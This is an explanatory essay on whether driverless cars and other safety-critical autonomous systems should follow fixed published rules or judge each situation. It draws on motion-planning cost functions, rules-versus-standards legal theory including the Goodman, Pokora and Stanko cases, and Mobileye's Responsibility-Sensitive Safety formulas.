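# Fixed public rules or judgment in the moment: how safety-critical autonomous systems should decide

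## What is being decided, and when

Safety-critical autonomous systems are machines that move through shared space, or direct others through it, without a person making each choice, and whose errors can injure or kill. Examples include driverless cars, automated ships and aircraft collision-avoidance equipment. These machines face situations in which safety, the law and the interests of people nearby conflict. Designers can build them to weigh each situation as it arises, or to follow rules set and published in advance so that others can anticipate what they will do. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about which is better, and most of their evidence comes from road traffic.

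Most of the difficulty arises in a common city situation. A driverless taxi has stopped behind a double-parked delivery van on a street with one lane each way. The traffic code forbids crossing the solid center line. A cyclist coming up on the taxi's left is also about to go around the van. A car is approaching in the oncoming lane, some way off.

Suppose the oncoming car is 150 meters away and doing 50 km/h. To pull out, pass the van and get back in, the taxi has to cover about 25 meters, which takes roughly six seconds at a gentle acceleration. The oncoming car covers 83 meters in that time, so the taxi is back in its lane with about 40 meters, or two seconds, to spare. If the taxi first waits three seconds for the cyclist to pass, the margin falls to zero. If the taxi goes immediately but the car is doing 65 km/h, the margin is well under a second. The taxi can go now and cut in front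 of the cyclist, let both the cyclist and the car pass before going, or stay behind the van until its driver comes back.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had to settle almost exactly this case. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told her that road rules can conflict, because a driver should not cross the line but should not obstruct traffic either.

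### How the taxi plans

An automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver) repeats three jobs throughout a trip. First, it perceives its surroundings by turning raw data from sensors, such as cameras and laser scanners, into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable type. This list contains less information than a person would see. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) point out in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that it may omit useful details such as posture, so the system may register a bicycle on the left but not that the rider is looking the other way. Second, the system predicts where each object will go. Third, its motion planner chooses a path and speed for the next several seconds.

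Autonomous vehicles usually plan about ten seconds ahead and continually update the plan as new data arrive, according to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), written by a group of Ford engineers with Gerdes. The detour around the van fits within those ten seconds, but the van driver's return probably doesn't, so a planner has no obvious way to tell a ten-second wait from a ten-minute one unless someone builds one in.

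Most planners pick among possible paths by giving each a cost and taking the cheapest. Gerdes and Thornton give a bare version:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the distance between the car's path and the ideal one at the $i$-th of $N$ moments, $\delta$ is the steering angle, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are weights that the programmers choose. Raising $C_2$ makes the steering gentler and less jerky but lets the car drift a little from the ideal path. Programmers can also add terms for delay or for coming close to a cyclist.

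They can also impose constraints, which are limits that no path may break, however low its total penalty. Constraints avoid the need to give collisions an enormous penalty, since very lopsided weights make the calculation unstable and can produce extreme maneuvers. Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint. The usual remedy is a "soft" constraint, which holds until the problem has no solution and then becomes a very high penalty.

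Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car meeting an obstacle that blocked its lane on a two-lane road. When they made the lane boundaries hard constraints, the car braked to a stop and stayed there, forming a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. When they softened the boundaries but kept a hard constraint against collisions, the car could pass on the left where the penalty for crossing was low, or use the shoulder. A Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, used a real car on an obstructed road with a double yellow line to show the effects of such design choices.

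The cost function above treats the world as known, but a vehicle has only partial information about it. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects driverless cars to rely on a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model the system never has the true state of the road, only a probability distribution over possible states, which engineers call its belief. It scores each action by the expected immediate reward plus the expected later reward, which is discounted. Creeping forward half a meter to see past the van can score well because it improves the belief, which can increase later reward. Such a system may learn its policy, the mapping from beliefs to actions, over many rounds of practice. In that case the engineers choose the reward but don't specify the response, and Roff warns that a novel situation may still produce behavior that nobody foresaw.

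### Where the moral choice enters

The moral choices in this software are choices about ordinary engineering quantities, so none of it needs a component labeled "ethics." In the van case, the choices are how much room to leave, how fast to go, and whether to cross the line.

For the first, D'Amato and colleagues draw three nested envelopes around the car. The outermost marks where other people's movements would start to spoil the ride. The middle one is the least distance that satisfies the duty of care, which legally requires reasonable care not to harm other road users. It can grow with speed, bad weather or the vulnerability of the person nearby. The innermost is contact, plus a buffer for sensor error. Somebody has to set the size of the middle envelope. Making it too small puts the cyclist at risk, but if it is too large, the taxi may never get past the van. D'Amato and colleagues add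 that an overcautious envelope can also rule out swerves that would have prevented a crash.

Speed is easy to overlook as a decision because the car chooses it before anything has happened. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to Waymo, as Shepardson reported for Reuters, the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked hard. That may well be right, but a car also chooses how fast to pass a row of double-parked vehicles outside a school, and that speed determines how much braking can achieve.

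Whether the car should cross the line depends partly on how the traffic code is worded. Some codes let drivers cross to avoid an obstruction, and D'Amato and colleagues think a car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one when crossing is reasonably safe. Where the code explicitly forbids crossing, they would keep the car behind the line unless a collision is imminent, and have the developer raise the problem with the regulator. Crossing can also be dangerous. *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic*, from the German technology site heise, describes a Waymo in San Francisco that crossed a solid line to overtake a group on electric scooters and unicycles, met several oncoming cars, and spent at least 30 seconds in the wrong lane. Waymo called it a one-off. Thirty seconds is about three planning horizons, so no single plan could have covered the whole maneuver.

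### Fixed, published, foreseeable

The vocabulary for arguing about such choices comes largely from law. A *rule* is a command whose content is settled before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h. A *standard* is a command whose content is settled case by case, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." Legal scholars have long compared the effort needed to write and apply each. Traffic law uses both. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model that US states adapt, requires a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent," while some states also set absolute speed limits. In a machine, however, a standard soon becomes a rule. D'Amato and colleagues note that a developer has to translate "reasonable and prudent" into a number the car can follow.

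*Situational judgment*, or discretion, means that the system weighs the interests at stake when the situation arises. *Precommitment* means fixing the response in advance so that it will not be reconsidered in the moment. In a planner, a hard constraint against crossing the solid line is a precommitment, while a penalty for crossing it leaves room for judgment. Programmers also set the weight of that penalty in advance, but doing so settles less of the system's behavior. A company that uses the constraint can say today that the taxi will stay behind the van. If it uses the penalty instead, it can state the weight, but it would have to run the software on the cyclist's actual position and speed to find out what the taxi will do.

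*Predictability* is how well a given observer can foresee what the system will do. It depends on the observer because an engineer can replay the scene on a computer, while the cyclist has a second or two and a view of the taxi's rear bumper.

People who call for "public rules" tend to conflate whether designers have fixed the system's response in advance, whether they have published it, and whether bystanders can foresee it. One of these can be true without the others. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco pedestrian whom Bindley interviewed, had just cleared the front of a Waymo in a crosswalk when it began to accelerate. Surprised, he guessed that the company had changed the programming to make the car more aggressive. He was right that Waymo had been working to make its cars "confidently assertive." But he learned of the change from the car's movement. Even if Waymo had fixed this behavior in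 advance, an unpublished rule could not have helped him foresee it.

Publishing the rules alone would not have done much more. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a public set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, gives formulas for safe following and sideways distances. These are useful to an engineer or a court, but a cyclist who had studied them would still have to calculate the distances from speeds and braking limits while riding.

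People can also foresee what a driver will do when nobody has fixed or published a rule. Human drivers in cities routinely cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle, as Gerdes and Thornton observe, and other drivers expect it even though the written code may forbid it. Written rules can also be a poor guide to what drivers do. Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to halt completely, as the code requires, and the other drivers kept rolling. A published rule helps bystanders when it is short enough to remember and the vehicles on the street follow it, including after the next software update.

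### From trolleys to ordinary traffic

For years most writing on the ethics of driverless cars concerned a much rarer event, in which a car cannot avoid a crash and must hit either a pedestrian who has stepped out or the traffic in the next lane. This is a version of the "trolley problem," which philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. In the original, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Basl and Behrends wrote in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that accident scenarios had dominated both public and academic discussion. The Moral Machine, an online survey, gathered millions of answers to such dilemmas.

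Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, trace the fascination to a difference between human drivers, who act on split-second instinct in a crash, and computers, which may be fast enough to carry out a decision that someone made long before. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose defense of the trolley problem Roff discusses, adds that programmers have time to get the answer right and so bear more responsibility when it is wrong. That argument is sound within its limits, but it applies equally to the van.

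Many researchers came to reject trolley cases as an example of the choices these systems face. Trolley cases involve one decision with certain outcomes, while a planner makes a long series of decisions based on probabilities. Roff also argues that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs at such dilemmas, with someone specifying the right answer beforehand, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Sensors cannot reliably detect the details that the dilemmas depend on. A car with enough time and grip to choose between two victims will often be able to stop.

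The dilemmas still have some relevance. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes accepts the industry's reply that it programs for safety and not for trolley problems, but thinks it fair to ask what the car would do, since it will do something whether or not anyone designed that response. Ordinary traffic deserves more attention, though, mainly because of scale. If software squeezes past cyclists, every car in the fleet does it, whereas a human driver with the same habit affects only the cyclists that driver meets.

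*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 specialists in automated driving about a case similar to the van case. A car carrying a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. The road has a double yellow line, and the opposite lane is empty. Across the interviews, the specialists gave priority to safety but disagreed about the law. Several treated obedience to traffic rules as a moral baseline, while others thought a car could override the rules for the sake of safety or fairness. One wanted cars to match the surrounding traffic even above the speed limit when keeping to the limit would add risk, but to obey the law at roundabouts where human drivers ignore it. A sample of 18 is weak evidence of how common each view is, but the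 disagreement resembles the wider dispute, which has three main positions.

Supporters of fixed public rules would keep the taxi behind the line even when this gap looks safe, because everyone else on the street can then plan around it. Supporters of situational judgment would have it weigh the gap, the cyclist and the delay in the moment, because no one can write a rule in advance for every street. Supporters of ranked rules would let it cross only under an exception its makers had stated in advance. They would put the rules in a fixed order, with the ban on crossing below some duties and above others.

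## What the law has learned about rules and standards

Legislatures and courts were choosing between rules and standards long before autonomous systems existed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the choice in economic terms. Someone has to work out what a legal command requires, and rules and standards differ in who does this, when, and how many times.

### What each form costs

Rules usually take more work to create than standards, because a legislature has to study the activity and settle the details before anyone acts. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" takes almost no study, but every driver has to work out what it means on this road today, and if there is a crash, a court has to work it out again. Because this work is repeated each time the standard applies, rules are better suited to frequent situations and standards to rare ones.

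Suppose a rule costs $900,000 more to write than a standard on the same subject, and saves $3 per decision in the time of drivers, police and courts. If $F$ is the extra cost of writing, $s$ the saving per decision and $n$ the number of decisions, the rule pays when

$$n > \frac{F}{s} = \frac{900{,}000}{3} = 300{,}000$$

In a city where drivers pass 10,000 double-parked vehicles a day, a rule about passing them saves as much effort in a month as it took to write. A rule for a situation that arises ten times a year would take 30,000 years to save that much.

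Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content a court will decide afterwards. A rule can therefore prevent accidents even where it saves nobody any time. How much this matters depends on who consults the law. Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, restates the model for three cases, all of which are mixed together in real populations. If nobody consults the law, the legislature need only compare the one-time cost of writing the rule with the cost of a court case multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If people take legal advice under either form, the comparison also includes the cost of that advice. If people look up rules but not standards, the legislature should also count their better precautions as a benefit of the rule.

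Posner then argues that no legislature could do this calculation. It would need to know the probability of an accident among people who know the law and among people who don't, the expected harm, the price of advice and more. A legislature that knew all that would usually know enough to write the rule itself. It could make rough guesses instead, but deciding how much effort to put into them raises the same problem again. Posner observes that courts don't reason this way either. They derive a rule when earlier cases on similar facts agree, and fall back on a standard when the cases are sparse or inconsistent. This is a good objection to using Kaplow's model as a procedure, but a weaker objection to using it as a list of factors to consider, and Posner accepts that economic models are often useful in that way.

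Rules are often criticized for fitting their purposes badly. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, as a solid center line does when the oncoming lane is empty for a kilometer. It is *under-inclusive* when it permits conduct that its purpose gives reason to forbid, such as driving at 50 km/h in thick fog, which is legal on many streets. Kaplow attributes bad fit to simplicity, which is separate from the timing that distinguishes rules from standards. A legislature can write a rule with a dozen exceptions for fog, schools and parked vans, and a court can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. The detailed rule fits better but takes more work to write and to learn.

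### Two railroad crossings

Under the theory, railroad crossings were a fairly clear case for a fixed duty. Drivers went over them constantly and the danger was always the same, so a fixed duty should soon have been worth the effort of setting it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes tried to set one in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927).

Nathan Goodman was driving a truck toward a railroad crossing in daylight, on a road he knew. A building beside the track blocked his view to the north until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, but the train that killed him was going at least 60, fast enough to cover the 243 feet between the building and the crossing in under three seconds. His widow sued the railroad and won before a jury, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who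 cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near "must stop and get out of his vehicle." He expected that stopping and looking would usually be enough. Where it was not, the driver had a fixed duty to get out, and Holmes wrote that courts should set such duties themselves instead of leaving the question of due care to juries.

The duty lasted less than seven years, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, drove up to a crossing with four tracks, where box cars on the nearest track blocked his view north. He stopped, looked, listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, still listening. A passenger train hit his truck on the second track. The lower courts applied *Goodman* and ruled against him without letting a jury decide, and the Supreme Court reversed them.

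Justice Benjamin Cardozo's opinion considers what would have happened if Pokora had got out to look. If he had left the truck on the first track, the railroad might have shunted the box cars into it. If he had left it at the curb, whatever he saw would have been out of date by the time he walked back, since a train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds. He might have been safer driving on with full attention. Drivers also hardly ever got out at crossings, and Cardozo thought courts should be especially careful about setting fixed duties that had no experience behind them. He agreed that Goodman deserved to lose, because Goodman had 18 feet of clear view and failed to look, but he called the remark about getting out unnecessary to that case and limited it. He left a jury to decide whether Pokora had been careful enough.

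Frequency was therefore a poor guide here, because crossings were common but differed in sightlines, number of tracks and places to stop. The relevant $n$ in Kaplow's calculation is the number of situations similar enough for one answer to be right in all of them. Holmes had also skipped most of the work needed to write a good rule. The court had only one accident in front of it and had not surveyed other crossings, and the duty it imposed sounded sensible but could get people killed.

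Cardozo did not reject fixed duties in general. He kept the duty to look where looking would help, and noted that some states required every driver to stop at every crossing, however clear the view. A needless stop delays a driver by a few seconds, while a needless walk along the tracks can be dangerous. This suggests testing any fixed duty by how much harm it does when it isn't needed. A duty to wait behind the center line would do little harm, though not none, because a stationary taxi is itself an obstacle, as the braking car was in Gerdes and Thornton's simulation.

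### Eighty-five miles an hour in Montana

Montana's speed law, dating from 1955, by contrast set no numerical limit for cars in daytime. It required a speed no greater than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. Early on a Sunday in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Chevrolet Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and some frost damage. The officer ticketed Stanko, and two juries in succession convicted him.

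The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) reversed the conviction and struck down that part of the statute as too vague. The judges had asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been reasonable where the officer stopped Stanko, and he could not give a number. When they asked about a new car with good brakes, on a clear day, on a dry interstate with light traffic, he again said that it depended on the place and, in the end, on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers were on the road, with no guidelines on what speed counted as a violation.

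The majority objected that the statute gave drivers no fair notice of what was illegal and in effect let each officer, judge and jury make the state's speed policy. The statute listed the factors to consider (traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the grade and width of the road, its surface, and the view ahead), but gave them no weights or order of priority. The court said that determining a reasonable speed on that road would require calculating sight and stopping distances, which is work for highway engineers and beyond the average driver or patrol officer.

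Three of the seven judges dissented. Chief Justice J. A. Turnage pointed out that Montanans had apparently understood the law for 43 years, but it had been the working daytime limit for only about 22 of them. A national limit of 55 miles an hour displaced it from 1974 until the mid-1990s, according to KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. Justice Jim Regnier's dissent is harder to answer. The officer had testified that at 85 miles an hour nobody could have stopped for an obstruction just over the crest of a hill, and farm vehicles used that road. A driver can be sure that a particular speed is too high without being able to name the highest reasonable speed.

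The ruling covered only criminal punishment for speed alone, under one state's constitution, and it left the reckless and careless driving laws in place. But Montana was the only state without a numerical daytime limit for cars, as Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reported, and within weeks the attorney general was asking the legislature to set one. The legislature did so the following year. Choosing a speed is about the most frequent decision drivers make, so Kaplow's model would have favored numerical limits from the start.

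The law that followed combines a rule with a standard. The Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions* gives drivers notice of fixed maximums, such as 25 miles an hour in urban districts and, on some highways, 70 by day and 65 by night. It lets a driver exceed the limit by 10 while overtaking in a marked passing zone on a two-lane road, where the limit alone would be over-inclusive. It also keeps the old duty to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed for the conditions, which covers unsafe driving within the maximums, so driving at 70 in fog is still an offense.

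### When the driver is software

The calculation that the Montana court thought beyond an ordinary driver is routine for a motion planner. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the time before the brakes take hold, and $a$ how hard it brakes. The officer had stayed between 249 and 374 feet behind Stanko without losing sight of the Camaro, so the court took the view ahead to be at least that long. Assume a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, at 22.5 feet per second per second. From 85 miles an hour the car needs about 530 feet. To stop within 374 feet it must do no more than 68 miles an hour, and to stop within 249 feet, no more than 53. Software that reacts in half a second could do 81 or 65.

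So the same statute, on the same road on the same morning, yields anything from 53 to 81 miles an hour, depending on the assumptions chosen. The car needs a single number, as Ford's engineers noted of following distances, and anyone turning a whole traffic code into software meets the same problem in many provisions. A developer who picks 68 has written a private rule to apply a public standard, but a court can still decide after a crash that 68 was too fast. Under Montana's old law, a developer who asked the state for a safe figure beforehand would have received the same answer as the judges did.

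Software also changes Kaplow's cost comparison. A human driver interprets a standard afresh on each trip, but a developer pays for the interpretation once, during design, and applying it another million times costs almost nothing. The saving from a rule therefore depends on the number of developers. If a ready-made rule would spare each developer the $200,000 cost of interpreting a standard, the $900,000 rule saves money once there are five developers, however many decisions their cars make. This weakens the argument that frequent situations favor rules for the driver, but the argument still holds for everyone else. Courts still judge crashes one at a time, and the cyclist beside the taxi still has to guess what the developer took "reasonable" to mean.

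Every car in a fleet also follows the same interpretation. That removes one of the Montana court's worries, at least on the driver's side, since a thousand taxis with the same software will not differ about what speed is safe. But it also removes the safeguard of drivers disobeying a bad rule. Drivers seem largely to have ignored Holmes's duty to get out, which Cardozo called an uncommon precaution, and their disobedience limited the harm it could do. A fleet programmed to obey an equally bad rule would obey it at every crossing.

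Large fleets may also influence what a standard comes to mean. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator who does not know how much it costs companies to comply. Under a standard, the companies act first, and the regulator learns from their behavior before settling the requirement. This works well when companies can adjust cheaply after guessing wrong, but less well when some of them are large relative to the market, because they will choose their early behavior to influence the requirement. A rule set in advance prevents this. The paper's applications come from financial regulation, but robotaxis fit both conditions, since a software update is a cheap adjustment and a company that runs most of the driverless cars in a city is large relative to that market. If its taxis cross double yellow lines every day,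 that practice may become the evidence of what is reasonable for a taxi to do.

*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) argues that when a state does not enforce a rule, people can tell fairly clearly and can break the rule to some extent without fear. When a state does not enforce a standard, people find it harder to tell and may keep complying because they are unsure. A fleet operator sees the results of far more trips than any single driver does, so it should find out sooner which rules the police do not enforce. It might also be better at telling when a standard is not enforced, which would weaken the advantage that Almendares and Gilbert find in standards.

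Computers could also make standards more attractive. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, the main drawback of a standard is uncertainty about how a court will apply it, and better legal search and prediction reduce it. A developer could in principle use thousands of past cases to estimate what speed a court would accept on a road like Stanko's. This only helps where relevant cases exist, and courts have judged very few involving machines that react in half a second rather than human drivers.

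### A command for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, go further and predict that lawmakers will no longer need to choose between the two. A legislature would state a goal, such as fewer deaths without too much delay, and machines would translate it into a catalog of simple commands covering every possible scenario. When someone faced a decision, a machine would send them the command that applied, which Casey and Niblett call a *microdirective*. Stanko's dashboard might have shown 66 miles an hour on a straight stretch and 48 before a crest. A microdirective is clear to the person who gets it, like a rule, and fits the circumstances, like a standard. In their view, this gives lawmakers the benefits of both forms without the drawbacks of either.

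A driverless taxi already works somewhat like this, since its planner turns general weights into a specific path. The main difference is that the company chose the weights. A system of microdirectives would move that choice to the legislature, which may well be an improvement. But before a machine can direct the taxi to pull out around the van or wait, somebody must still decide how much extra risk to the cyclist is acceptable to save the passenger a minute. Legislatures seldom state such tradeoffs explicitly. Montana's statute listed factors but not their weights, and more computing power would not have supplied them.

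Another risk is that legislatures will narrow the goal to suit the machine. The legal scholar Hildebrandt notes that using software to spot ambiguous or contradictory norms comes close to advising legislatures to restrict themselves to what code can handle. Hildebrandt concludes that law whose legal effect comes directly from a computer's output has no future in a constitutional democracy, though software may still reshape law in less dramatic ways. Whatever the goal, people would still change their behavior to get the outcomes they want, even under personalized commands, as Kominers (2020) points out in *To Thine Own Self Be True?* If the system allowed higher speeds to cars whose sensors reported good brakes, some owners would rig the sensors.

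Another objection is that people might be unable to contest a microdirective. One would have told Stanko the maximum legal speed, which the attorney general could not. But Stanko won because he could make the state explain itself in court, and its explanation was inadequate. *Complying with Microdirectives* (2023), an essay reposted on the blog Eponymous Pickle, imagines a system so complex that nobody can explain its reasoning, though prosecutors can still use its records against anyone who ignored it. The essay compares this system to today's speed cameras, which send the ticket to the car's owner and leave the owner to prove that someone else was driving. The system is hypothetical, and a legislature could require reasons and a right of appeal. But those safeguards would cost money in each dispute, which would bring back part of the expense that microdirectives were supposed to eliminate.

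Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The death of law?*, accept that some benefits of data-driven personalization are worth pursuing, but argue that a government may pursue them only in ways consistent with the agency that the law ought to accord to individuals. An instruction at each corner gives people much less to reason with than a general rule, which they can plan around, argue about and occasionally decide to break, taking the consequences. This worry applies less to an autonomous taxi, which has no agency for the law to respect, than to the people around it.

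Probably the most serious difficulty with microdirectives in traffic is that other road users need to predict what a vehicle will do, but the directive is addressed only to that vehicle. In a post on a University of Oxford law blog, Endicott argues that if each person had their own law, a community would have no general norms left, except perhaps one giving force to the machine's commands. On the street with the double-parked van, the oncoming driver can today expect the taxi to stay behind the solid line, or at least to do what taxis usually do there. If the taxi followed an entry from a catalog, the driver would need to know which entry. Publishing the catalog would not help much, because ten features of a scene with ten possible values each already make ten billion entries, which would take more than 300 years to read at one per second.

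The machine could send matching commands to everyone, one for the oncoming driver to slow down and one for the taxi to go. That could work among connected vehicles, but the cyclist would also need a device, and would have only a second or two to notice the command, understand it and trust that the taxi had received the matching one.

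## The case for fixed public rules

The cyclist beside the taxi has no device to receive a machine's commands, but can still use a rule learned beforehand. If the city's driverless taxis never cross a solid line, the cyclist can move out around the van without checking whether the taxi will pull out too, and the oncoming driver has no reason to slow down. Neither needs to know anything about the taxi's sensors, its passenger or the weights in its planner. Supporters of fixed public rules think knowing the rule in advance matters more with machines than with human drivers, because people find machines harder to read.

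### Predicting a machine

*Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars* (Surden and Williams, 2016) starts with how pedestrians and drivers keep out of each other's way today. They use their own mental states to guess what someone else is thinking and about to do, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. People do this instantly and without noticing, and Surden and Williams think it prevents a great deal of harm.

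The method works poorly on a driverless car. Until recently, people controlled the machines that could move freely, such as cars, while computers controlled only machines confined to a narrow path, such as elevators. An elevator is easy to predict because it can only go up or down. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Predictability, and Law*, Surden and Williams accept that driverless cars will probably be safer than human drivers and that their engineers can predict them quite well, but they are concerned that pedestrians cannot predict what the cars will do.

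A public rule can limit the taxi's movements somewhat as a shaft limits an elevator's, so the cyclist has fewer possibilities to consider. This argument comes from general psychology, not from observing people around driverless cars, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is. Some people may also take advantage of a car they know will stop.

### What the machine cannot know

Rules also require less of the machine. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed that a car in an emergency follow a few general rules: slow down, avoid people, avoid obstacles as they come up, and stay in the lane. The car would still make some tradeoffs, because Smith would give these rules weights. But the list is short enough for anyone to learn.

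His main reason was that a car choosing between victims could not determine what another driver was about to do, how many people were in the next car, or how badly a given maneuver would hurt them.

Smith adds that the automatic emergency systems already on sale in 2015 sometimes reacted to objects that weren't there and missed objects that were, yet still saved lives. False alarms are a reason to prefer simple responses, because a car that slows down in its lane for a nonexistent pedestrian usually causes only annoyance, while one that swerves into the next lane may kill somebody. Justice Cardozo's opinion on railroad crossings suggested judging a duty by how much harm it does when it isn't needed, and "slow down and stay in the lane" does fairly well by that test.

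Smith accepts that the simple rules will sometimes lead to a crash that a cleverer maneuver would have avoided. Tens of thousands of people die on US roads every year, and he would tolerate some failures to get the larger benefits of automation sooner.

Fixed rules are also arguably fairer. When engineers decide that a car will brake and stay in its lane, they don't know who will be in front of it, and the car never compares the people it finds there. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had a similar concern when it ruled out choosing between people by age, sex or other personal features. But a rule can still favor one group over another. Staying in the lane protects people on the sidewalk but puts anyone already in the road at greater risk, and whoever writes the rule can know that in advance.

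### Rules that outsiders can check

A company can try to show that its cars are safe by driving them a long way and counting the crashes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye calculate how far it would have to drive. Human drivers in the US have about one fatal accident per million hours. If the public will accept only machines that are a thousand times safer, the company needs about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. Even then, a system that averages one fatal crash per billion hours has about a 37 percent chance of having none in that time. The company would also have to repeat the driving after any change to the planning software.

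The required mileage depends heavily on the thousandfold target, which is Mobileye's own assumption. By the same arithmetic, a company that only wanted to match human drivers would need more than 30 million miles, which a large robotaxi fleet could drive. The point about software changes holds for either target, though, because companies update their cars far more often than they could repeat such a test.

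If a car follows an explicit rule, engineers can check the rule itself. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports such a check of Mobileye's following-distance rule. The researchers wrote the rule in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that cars obeying it do not collide with the car in front. They then converted their model into ordinary code in a way that preserves the proof, and used that code to detect simulated cars that broke the rule. After a real crash, an investigator could similarly compare the distance in the car's log with the distance the rule required.

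*From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2021) proposes a broader kind of test. People presume that a human who passes a short driving exam has common sense, so they give the new driver the benefit of the doubt about everything the exam left out. De Freitas and colleagues argue that a machine should not get that presumption, and that examiners should test its common sense when they test it on the rules of the road. Among other things, its driving should be predictable (people can anticipate it from past behavior), reasonable (it does not offend their sense of logic or justice), and uniform (it treats similar situations alike). An examiner could test uniformity by showing the taxi the same double-parked van twenty times, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the van's color.

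Fixed rules make it easier for a system to pass tests of predictability and uniformity, but not necessarily tests of reasonableness. De Freitas and colleagues want cars to know when to break a road rule and by how much, so their work supports public testing more than strict obedience to rules.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the most developed attempt to write fixed rules for a driverless car. It expresses the duty of care mathematically, starting from five common-sense rules: the car must not hit someone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way when another driver fails to give it, must take care where it cannot see far, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

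For the first rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out how far a car must stay behind the one in front so that it can stop in time if that car suddenly brakes hard:

$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $d$ is the minimum gap between the two cars, and $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The response time $\rho$ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

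The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, pessimistically assuming that it was speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which the formula subtracts because the rear car can use that stretch of road too.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 meters per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 and $b_{\max}$ is 8. The rear car travels 10.25 meters before braking and reaches 21 meters per second. Then

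$$d = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{2 \times 4} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 10.3 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ meters}$$

This is two seconds of driving, about what the familiar two-second rule would give.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation dangerous when the gap falls below $d$, and each car must then make a *proper response*. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than $a$. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops first, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

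A similar formula covers sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. The taxi has to brake if it got too close to the car ahead, or stop drifting if it moved toward a car beside it. It works out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limits. If another driver fails to respond properly, the taxi must also take evasive action where it can, but only within the limits set by its proper responses to other vehicles.

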